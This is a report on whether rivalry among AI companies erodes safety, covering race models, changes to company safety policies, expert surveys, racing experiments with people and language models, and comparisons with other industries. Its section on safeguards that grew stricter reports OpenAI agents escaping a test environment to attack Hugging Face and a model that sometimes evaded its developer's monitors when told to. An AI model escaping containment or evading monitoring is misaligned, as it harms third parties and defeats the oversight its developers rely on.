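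Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to illustrate rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. It spent heavily to build one and tested it in 1945, even though some of its physicists still worried about igniting the atmosphere, which their own calculations had shown to be improbable.

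This fits the model, but rivalry can't be the whole explanation. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

Emery-Xu and colleagues base their case for openness partly on the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build more missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible information about Soviet missiles might have prevented the race. The missile race is a good example of a country overestimating a rival, but its main danger was that both sides would end up with more missiles, whereas the model is about accidents during development.

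In practice, nobody knows how decisive the race among AI companies is. Decisiveness is separate from the size of the prize. A company could believe that the first to build AGI will dominate the world, which would raise *e*, but also think that a two-month lead barely changes its chance of being first. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is likely to be high when developers are sure of the remaining steps and expect quick progress. If so, disclosing capabilities would be safer early in a race than near its end. They also warn that hype about rapid, certain progress could lead developers to cut corners.

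Telling a rival how to build an AI system also differs from telling it how capable the system is. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs that immediately publish all their findings about capability slow down to the pace they would choose together. None can get ahead, so speed no longer helps a lab win the prize, and each lab bears in full the danger that its research adds to. Actual publication would probably achieve less, because labs publish late and withhold some work, and foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, can read what they publish.

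### When the loser can cause the disaster

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. But every frontier company trains and runs its own models, so a company in third place could also have a serious accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore also analyzed the case where overall safety is a weighted average of both sides' precautions, with a weight of *γ* on the winner's and 1 − *γ* on the loser's.

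This makes both sides less careful. A developer's precautions still slow it down as much as before, but they now provide only part of the safety it depends on. With two developers, a fully decisive race, *μ* = 1 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.5 in the original model. If the winner and the loser contribute equally to safety, each developer chooses 0.25, and the risk rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Lower enmity reduces the effect, because a developer that does not mind losing still wants the winner's AI to work, and its own precautions now make that more likely.

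The loser's carelessness may also matter more if the gap between the two is wide. In the original model, a longer lead always makes the leader safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves a risky technology unused until it has caught up. So whether a long lead improves safety may depend on how much the company behind minds losing.

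### More companies, more danger?

In the original model, adding teams always raises the risk when teams know every team's capability or none. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk if *μ* is high. With an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent. With *μ* = 5, the same change lowers it from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks in this version, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that a weak one will win.

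*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI arrives sooner and with a higher chance of catastrophe. Above a critical number of companies, even the one that builds AGI can expect to lose from building it, yet all of them keep racing.

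A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose five companies each value winning safely at 100, losing safely at 0 and a catastrophe at −100, and the race has a 60 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The company that wins can expect 40 − 60 = −20. Before the race, each company has a one-in-five chance of winning, so it expects 8 − 60 = −52. A company that drops out while the other four carry on at the same risk expects −60. Every company therefore stays in, although all of them would get 0 if nobody raced. University of Chicago Harris School (2026) quotes Dziuda's explanation that companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Each company only has to expect the others to carry on for this to happen, even if none of them hates or distrusts another.

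In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving companies more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on danger depends on the number of companies. When there are few, more resources can make the race safer because companies spend some of them on safety. A company that convincingly commits to caution can lead its rivals to slow down too.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is less encouraging about commitment. When one of three labs slows down slightly, the others do too if the commercial prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have without it. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up.

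In the same model, the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of racing labs, from 53 per cent with two to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. If the contest among three labs is half as decisive, the risk falls to 49 per cent. The model's settings were chosen to reproduce the 75 per cent figure, which comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these numbers are not forecasts. They do show how much the risk depends on the contest for first place. If speed no longer helped a lab to win the prize, the risk in this example would fall to 12 per cent, even if the labs felt the same about one another.

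*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that adding more makes everybody less reckless. In its model, players push a dangerous activity towards an unknown threshold beyond which nobody survives, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity are stable. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so the disagreement comes from how the models are set up, not from a difference in outlook. The claim that more companies increase the danger is therefore less secure than the claim that enmity increases it.

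### One prize, one disaster and the price of safety

Most of these models have a single prize. In reality, companies release new AI models every few months, several make money at once, and a company that loses one round can try again. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that companies release too early when the first to market has an advantage, but may also wait too long because they want to learn from their rivals' experiments.

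Armstrong and colleagues' model also leaves no room for promises, because its teams race only once, choose their level of safety once, and cannot respond to what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead study firms that can pause and restart as they watch each other. The original model therefore omits doubt about whether a rival will keep its word. In Roussel and colleagues' model, that doubt alone can stop the two states from pausing together. Agreements may do more to reduce this kind of distrust than any other.

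These models include a single disaster that hurts everybody equally, so they are a poor guide to how companies handle smaller failures that mostly hurt the company responsible, such as a leak of customer data.

The most important assumption is that safety always slows a team down. In the original model, each unit of safety lowers performance by one unit. Suppose it lowers performance by only half a unit, perhaps because some of the work also makes the product better. Repeating the first calculation with *c* − *s*/2 as the score gives *s* = 2*μ*/(*en*), so halving the performance lost to safety does as much good as halving enmity. With *μ* = 1 and an enmity of 1, two teams would now take every precaution, and the risk with five would fall from 80 to 60 per cent. If safety didn't slow teams down at all, every team would choose complete safety, however much it distrusted the others.

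## Have AI companies taken less care because of their rivals?

In most of the models above, a company takes less care when a rival it does not want to lose to is close behind. Since 2023, AI companies have weakened several parts of their safety margins and strengthened others. It is hard to show that rivals caused the weakening, because over the same years AI systems became more capable, automated testing spread, the companies grew much larger, and the American government became less interested in regulation.

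The best evidence would be a company's own statement that it took less care because of its competitors. Even that needs some caution, because blaming competitors makes a company look better than admitting it wanted the revenue. Staff testimony is somewhat weaker, since the people who talk to journalists may be the unhappiest ones and may not know why managers chose a release date. Timing alone proves very little, because competition has intensified almost without a break since ChatGPT came out, so nearly anything a company has done since then coincides with it.

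### Testing before release

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023. By April 2025, its staff and outside testers sometimes had only days to evaluate a new model, eight people told the Financial Times. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), which summarizes that report, adds that they described less thorough tests and fewer resources. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the model as o3 and reports that, according to the sources, OpenAI shortened testing to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester thought this was a time to be "more cautious, not less", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

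This staff testimony is better than most because several people gave similar accounts and the sources named the rivals. But they were anonymous, and the contrast between six months and a few days probably overstates the decline in testing. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published days after the newspaper report, OpenAI said it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A model that differs less from its predecessor needs less new testing. OpenAI had also built automated tests to keep up with the faster schedule, while experts continued to do "deep dives". Software may repeat in an afternoon a test that once took people weeks, so fewer days need not mean less testing.

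That explanation may account for much of the drop, but it doesn't fully address the testers' complaints, which were about thoroughness and resources as well as time. OpenAI also chose the faster schedule itself, and competition may have influenced that choice.

All these figures are about one company, OpenAI. Bengio and colleagues note that even policymakers have little information about how developers test their models, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's competitors made similar cuts.

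### Late and missing safety reports

Developers usually publish a safety report, called a system card or model card, when they release an important model. In 2025 several of these reports were late or missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August.

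The day after GPT-4.1 came out, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". OpenAI decides which models count as frontier, so it can publish less without breaking that promise.

The link to competition here is based on timing. Google explained that it considered Gemini 2.5 Pro an experimental release, and said it had already tested the model. A late report does not prove that the testing was late, but it prevents outsiders from checking the tests while the first customers are using the model.

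Companies now have less freedom to stay silent about safety. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) put the maximum fine for a company that breaks its own policy at $1 million per violation, though they think the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. Anthropic went further in February 2026 and committed to a risk report on all its public models every three to six months.

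### Staff and computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led that work, resigned in May 2024. According to Windows Central, he complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

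Leike was a senior manager speaking under his own name, so his account is good evidence that OpenAI put products ahead of safety research. It is weaker evidence that rivals were the cause, since a company without rivals might also favour the work that sells.

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the newspaper and OpenAI describe the same arrangement, in which different senior staff handle biological risks and cyber risks. OpenAI says these staff all report to its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job, but no single team now assesses all the risks together.

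Constantin also reported that the company described the change as streamlining before a share listing. AI companies have been competing to list early, so rivalry might have contributed, but this is a guess based on timing. The reorganisation is also weak evidence that the company took less care.

### What the safety policies let companies do

Most frontier companies now publish policies on how they will handle severe risks. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, graded 12 of these policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54, so the field's inexperience doesn't fully explain the low scores.

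They also found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments between versions without clearly explaining why. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. The scores measure what companies had written by the end of 2025, and a company can be more or less careful in practice than on paper.

Under several policies, companies measure their own risk against that of their competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards fall across the industry. All three leading American companies now have such a provision. The table compares OpenAI's 2025 update, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

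| | What other developers do | What the company may do | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, April 2025** | One releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Change its own requirements | It must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective |
| **Google, April 2026** | They offer equally capable public models with few safeguards | Treat the extra risk from its own release as low | This is one of several considerations, and concerns misuse |
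| **Anthropic, February 2026** | They are close to building equally capable AI and have not shown that they can contain it | Continue without meeting the standard it recommends to the industry | It must still delay if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors are careful |

OpenAI's clause, "we may adjust our requirements", has the most conditions. OpenAI must announce any change, so outsiders would at least learn of it. But OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival's safeguards were comparable to its own, and a company that already thinks badly of a rival will find it easier to conclude that the rival's safeguards are not comparable.

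Google reasons that if similar models are already available with few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". This is reasonable for one company considered alone, because an attacker who can get help from an unprotected model has little need of a second one. But if two companies both have weak safeguards, each can use the other's to justify its own, and neither achieves much by improving alone. This resembles the assurance game, in which being careful is worthwhile only if the other side is careful too. Google acknowledges that some of its precautions would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection", and Google DeepMind (2025) had earlier called security a "collective-action problem".

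The reasoning works for misuse, because an attacker can choose the least protected model. It does not work for a model that acts against its developer's instructions, because a rival's badly behaved model doesn't make a company's own model any safer. Google's framework partly reflects this distinction. It does not list rivals' safeguards among its considerations for releasing models that could greatly speed up AI research. For preventing theft, though, Google may accept security that only matches what others give to similar models.

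These clauses are good evidence that companies consider their rivals' conduct when deciding how careful to be, but they don't show that OpenAI or Google has lowered a particular safeguard as a result.

### What Anthropic removed in 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards as its models' capabilities became more dangerous. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, describes the policy's central promise in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic would pause developing and deploying its models, whatever anyone else did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next capability level.

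Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two standards differ most for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, detailed records of its development work, and systematic checks of its models' behavior. It expects to lead the industry but gives no guarantee of how safe such AI will be.

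Anthropic said it made the change in response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, it argued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Firstpost reports that Anthropic, in a statement to Business Insider, attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

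This is the clearest documented case of a company weakening a safety commitment because of rivals, since the company said so itself, though it also gave other reasons. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not confidently say they were safe, but the tests did not show that they were dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. The US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth. The strictest security might also be beyond the reach of any company acting alone; the research organisation RAND describes its top standard as "currently not possible".

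Competition still plays a part in each of these reasons, because a company that waits for a clearer test or for a safeguard to become available falls behind any close rivals.

Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals overtook it, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it distrusted what rivals would do in the future. It doubted that they would take enough care, and it believed the world would be worse off if they led. Other companies could make the same argument about Anthropic.

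The new policy still includes some conditional promises. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. This resembles the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which can take more care when its lead is longer. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make a strong argument that they have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. If only one competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

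Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is what one would expect from a company in an assurance game. But the promise depends on evidence about all of them, so one secretive rival could be enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the appendix containing these promises.

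According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outside observers think Anthropic broke its word, and some have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. If rival companies conclude the same, they will have less reason to rely on each other's promises. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, blames the companies for the competition they now cite. He argues in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* that they spent years stalling regulation that could have bound them all.

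### Smaller changes with other explanations

Anthropic had loosened its policy before. In October 2024 it lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. That May it narrowed its security standard for dangerous models, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It first put safeguards of that level into operation the same month.

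Only the timing connects these changes to the race. A company in a hurry might well weaken a standard just before it has to meet it, but Anthropic gave reasons for each change that had nothing to do with competitors. It said that frequent assessments had left its staff too little time for thorough ones, and that the safety levels had proved an awkward way to organise the tests. On insiders, it said that few employees could steal a model and that it thought misuse by many outside customers more likely.

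The same is true of OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to stop treating persuasion as one of the dangers its framework covers. Fortune (2025) reported that tests of whether a model could spread disinformation, which had been mandatory, became voluntary. OpenAI said it would deal with the problem through rules for its models' behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

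### Safeguards that grew stricter

AI companies have tightened costly safeguards several times while competition was intensifying, so competition does not always lead them to take less care.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, including software that blocks dangerous questions and answers. It says its own policy forced it to develop them, and calls the cost reasonable. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added precautions in 2025 because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a danger threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, judges that Google's 2026 revision improved its framework overall, though the company still relies mainly on its own judgment.

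Anthropic also held back a product at the start of the current race. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and initially used it for safety research instead of selling it. When it began to release Claude the following year, it explained that the gap between Claude and what was already public had shrunk. The case supports both sides, because Anthropic gave up a chance to be first but held back only until others had caught up.

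OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the most detailed counter-example. In July, some of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its next model, Astra, might have crossed the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behavior, on models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also began to monitor models more widely, which it estimated added about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored work.

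OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and initially let only a small group of testers use the model's most advanced hacking abilities. The company wrote that these steps brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that part of the urgency came from the need to prepare for similar developments elsewhere. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI described the measures as both a response to the attack and part of a broader tightening of standards.

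OpenAI delayed Astra only briefly, releasing it on 3 September, less than four weeks after the warning about its hacking ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessor at resisting misuse and staying within its instructions, but harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI knew of this weakness and was still investigating it when it released the model.

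The accident may explain OpenAI's response better than any change in competition does. The attack embarrassed the company and showed that its own systems were unsafe, which gave it an ordinary business reason to act. Its response is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle dangers that mostly affect others.

Companies have also accepted losses by refusing customers. In early 2026 Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Axios reported that OpenAI announced a deal hours later to supply models for classified networks, though OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Anthropic kept its limits despite competition, but a rival quickly took the business, much as Anthropic had feared would happen if it paused development. The refusal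 may also have won Anthropic customers, since Axios reported that it rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the following days.

### What experts believe

Bengio and colleagues conclude that competition worsens the trade-off between speed and safety, but they are more cautious about how companies have responded. Few outsiders have checked whether developers follow their safety policies, and no standard external audit exists. One study of earlier voluntary promises, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, found that companies did most to mark AI-generated content and least to protect their models from theft. One possible explanation is that companies did less on the precautions that slow them down most, but the pattern could have other causes.

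For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The experts answered in three rounds in late 2025 and rated only the risks they knew about.

One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that developers or state-like actors race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts rated its severity at 3.49 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, level at the top of the list with dangerous AI capabilities and with AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. They estimated a 16.6 per cent chance of a catastrophe from competition, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments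 carried on as they were. The estimate fell to about 7 per cent if they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

So the experts expected racing to be very harmful, and perhaps unusually easy to make safer. Saeri and colleagues warn that the large fall may be partly due to the high starting point, which left more room for improvement. They also say the percentages summarize beliefs and are not measured frequencies. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competition was not among the five chosen most often.

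The study's ratings can't test whether racing makes unsafe releases more likely, because its definition already assumes that it does. The definition also combines companies with states, so the ratings can't separate fear of the company race from fear of the national one.

### What would settle the matter

A good test would compare how long a company tested each model with how close it thought its nearest rival was. For every release, researchers would need the date testers received the finished model, the planned and actual release dates, the staff hours and computing power spent on tests, and the tests the company planned but skipped. They would also need the company's internal forecasts of rivals' releases, because a company reacts to the lead it believes it has.

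If rivalry reduces care, we would see companies test less when they expect a smaller gap between themselves and their rivals, even among models that are equally new, dangerous and suited to automated tests. Comparisons of testing time across years would also need some adjustment for the speed of research. Fortune (2026) reported that by September 2026, OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day that its human researchers worked. A rival with similar agents could advance much further during a week of testing than it could have in 2023.

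A rival's unexpected launch would be especially informative about whether competition makes companies less careful. Suppose a company plans 60 days of tests, a rival unexpectedly launches a similar model on day 20, and the company releases its own on day 30 with half the tests undone. The model and the testing methods have not changed in those ten days, so the rival's launch is the most likely cause. OpenAI's rush to release ChatGPT after hearing about Anthropic's chatbot looks like such a case, but the published accounts don't list the tests that OpenAI skipped. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access to a company, could record changes to a test plan as they happened.

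## What do experiments and other industries show about competition and safety?

Company records rarely show why a manager shortened a test. Researchers can set the rules of the race in an experiment, and some other industries have records of thousands or even millions of comparable decisions. None of this evidence comes from frontier AI companies, so its value depends on how closely each experiment or industry resembles their situation.

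### People racing in pairs

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited volunteers online to play companies racing in pairs to develop a technology. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 more than Safe in that round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. When the race ended, the player who had gone further won a prize of 100, which the two split if they tied.

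Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a cap of 60 per cent, a player who chose Unsafe half the time ran a 30 per cent risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback.

Suppose each player is either Safe throughout or Unsafe throughout. With a cap of 10 per cent, being Unsafe has the higher expected payoff whichever type the rival is. A cap of 60 per cent creates an assurance game, in which each player does best by matching the rival. Against a Safe rival, a player can expect 59 from being Safe and about 49 from being Unsafe. Against an Unsafe rival, the player can expect about 5 from being Safe and about 27 from being Unsafe. A cap of 90 per cent also creates an assurance game, but only narrowly.

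Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before they collected any data. They expected people to play more safely with a cap of 90 per cent than with one of 60, and they expected people who liked risk to choose Unsafe more often. But players chose Unsafe about equally often at both caps, and their appetite for risk, measured by a gambling task before the race, did not predict how they would play. The researchers then added the group with a 10 per cent cap, who chose Unsafe more often than the other two groups. So people responded to the level of danger, but not to the difference between 60 and 90 per cent.

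The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. The odds of choosing Unsafe nearly doubled after the rival had chosen it (a coefficient of about 0.64). A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 per cent of the time. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead.

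These last two findings are exploratory, meaning that the researchers hadn't predicted them and looked for them after seeing the data. If researchers check enough patterns, some will look convincing by chance, and the usual significance tests don't account for that search. The findings are good reasons to run another experiment in which researchers predict them in advance.

The finding about the rival's move is the stronger of the two. It held in several versions of the main analysis, though the estimate fell to 0.28 and became less certain when Fernández Domingos and Han accounted for some pairs being more reckless overall than others. The effect of falling behind was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions, and it applied only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were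 if anything more likely to choose Unsafe again.

The game's rules may also explain part of the effect of falling behind. Losers could not suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose risked nothing by choosing Unsafe and earned 1.4 more each round. An AI company in third place would still be taking a risk, because its models can cause an accident.

A setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone, including the most careful company. Real companies might therefore be more reckless than these players, since the public would suffer much of the harm from their mistakes. But the players had nothing to fear from a rival's mistakes, so they had less reason than AI companies to want everyone in the race to take fewer risks.

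The most serious limitation is that every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one. Players could also see each other's previous move, progress and accumulated risk. AI companies often distrust each other because they can't see these things, so the experiment leaves out much of what makes them suspicious.

### Language models in the same game

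Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. People had chosen Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in the first five rounds. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 for Claude Opus 5, 54 for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73 and 83 for three Gemini models.

Most of the models also varied less in how they played than people did. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns in how the races unfolded. People produced all eleven, but every race by Claude Opus 5 followed one of two, both of which began with both sides choosing Safe. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the cap was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano was harder to predict, and about half of its races fitted none of the common patterns. It chose Unsafe about as often as people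 did on average, but its choices depended much less on the rival's last move.

The wording of the prompt greatly affected how the models played. Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points across the models they tested this way. Human players' own attitudes to risk, by contrast, had almost no connection with how they played.

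Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five, so the rate did not rise steadily with the number of rivals. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so this is weak evidence about the effect of adding rivals.

It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues separately tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. They did not give that test to the seven models in the main comparison, which might have done better.

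These results are a poor guide to what executives would do. But they are evidence against the idea that a race forces everyone to behave alike, because rates of Unsafe play ranged from 17 to 83 per cent under the same rules.

### Racing to publish proteins

Biologists who work out a protein's three-dimensional structure want to publish first, because the first to publish gets more credit. They usually can't see how far along their rivals are. These conditions make their field a fairly close match for the AI race. The field also has the advantage that the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, scores every structure on technical quality.

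Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied about 20,000 protein structures. They used facts that researchers would have known at the start, such as how many papers already existed on a protein, to rank proteins by how often other scientists were likely to cite their structures. Teams working on proteins near the top of this ranking were about 60 per cent more likely to be racing a rival than teams working on proteins near the bottom. They also finished more than two months sooner, and their structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

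Hill and Stein tested whether promising proteins were simply harder to work on. Allowing for each protein's size and complexity reduced the estimated loss of quality by only about a tenth. They also looked at publicly funded groups that were set up to map as many kinds of protein as possible and published papers on only a fifth of their structures. Quality fell on promising proteins in these groups too, but by less. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between these groups and other teams to competition. By that measure, competition made teams finish promising proteins four months sooner and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average structure down to roughly the 34th percentile.

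Hill and Stein also surveyed researchers in several scientific fields and randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. When researchers believed a project was very competitive, they worked faster and did fewer quality checks. This is the closest evidence here about suspicion, because the survey varied researchers' belief in a close rival, whether or not one existed. If AI companies respond the same way, a company that overestimates its rivals' progress would test less than it needs to.

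Most of the damage was temporary, because other teams later produced better versions of the same structures. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971. It would have cost less for the first teams to slow down.

### Garages that compete for drivers

New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test and licenses private garages to carry it out. The state fixes the price, so garages can't attract drivers by charging less, but they can by passing cars that should fail, which pollutes the air for everyone. A driver whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

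*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 garages. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so each extra competitor meant that about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The first competitor seems to have had the largest effect, and additional competitors increased it up to about the sixth.

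Garages in crowded areas might have passed more cars for innocent reasons, such as getting newer cars. Bennett and colleagues allowed for each car's age, mileage, make and model, and then looked at cases where competition should not matter. Some garages tested only their own organisation's vehicles, so they had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when there were more garages nearby. The effect of competition was also close to zero for cars built from 2001 onwards, whose tests were harder to manipulate. Both results fit cheating much better than they fit an innocent explanation.

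Garages in their first year responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established garages did. These new garages had few loyal customers, and most closed within two years. They had no other way to attract drivers, whereas a new AI company can offer lower prices or a better model, so it may not respond to rivals in the same way.

State inspectors did not prevent the cheating. They carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, at least one for every garage, and took away or suspended 175 licences.

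Carmakers may behave similarly. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that links fiercer competition among manufacturers to more cheating on emissions.

### Nuclear plants and airlines

Around 2000, regulated utilities sold about half of America's nuclear reactors to independent companies that had to compete in electricity markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares how safety changed at the sold reactors and at those the utilities kept, which separates the effect of the sales from nationwide trends. The sold reactors became safer, if anything, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would cut corners. They had fewer fires and unplanned power changes, their workers received less radiation, and they also generated more electricity.

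In an article about the study, Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners took better care of their plants because shutdowns were expensive. A running reactor produced electricity much more cheaply than its fossil-fuel competitors, so its owner lost a large profit every day it was shut down. This incentive depended on a regulator that could close an unsafe plant.

The improvement is in doubt. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. It is safer to conclude that competition did no measurable harm, which still contradicts the policymakers' fears. These studies provide little evidence about the risk of a meltdown,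 because meltdowns are too rare to measure in this way.

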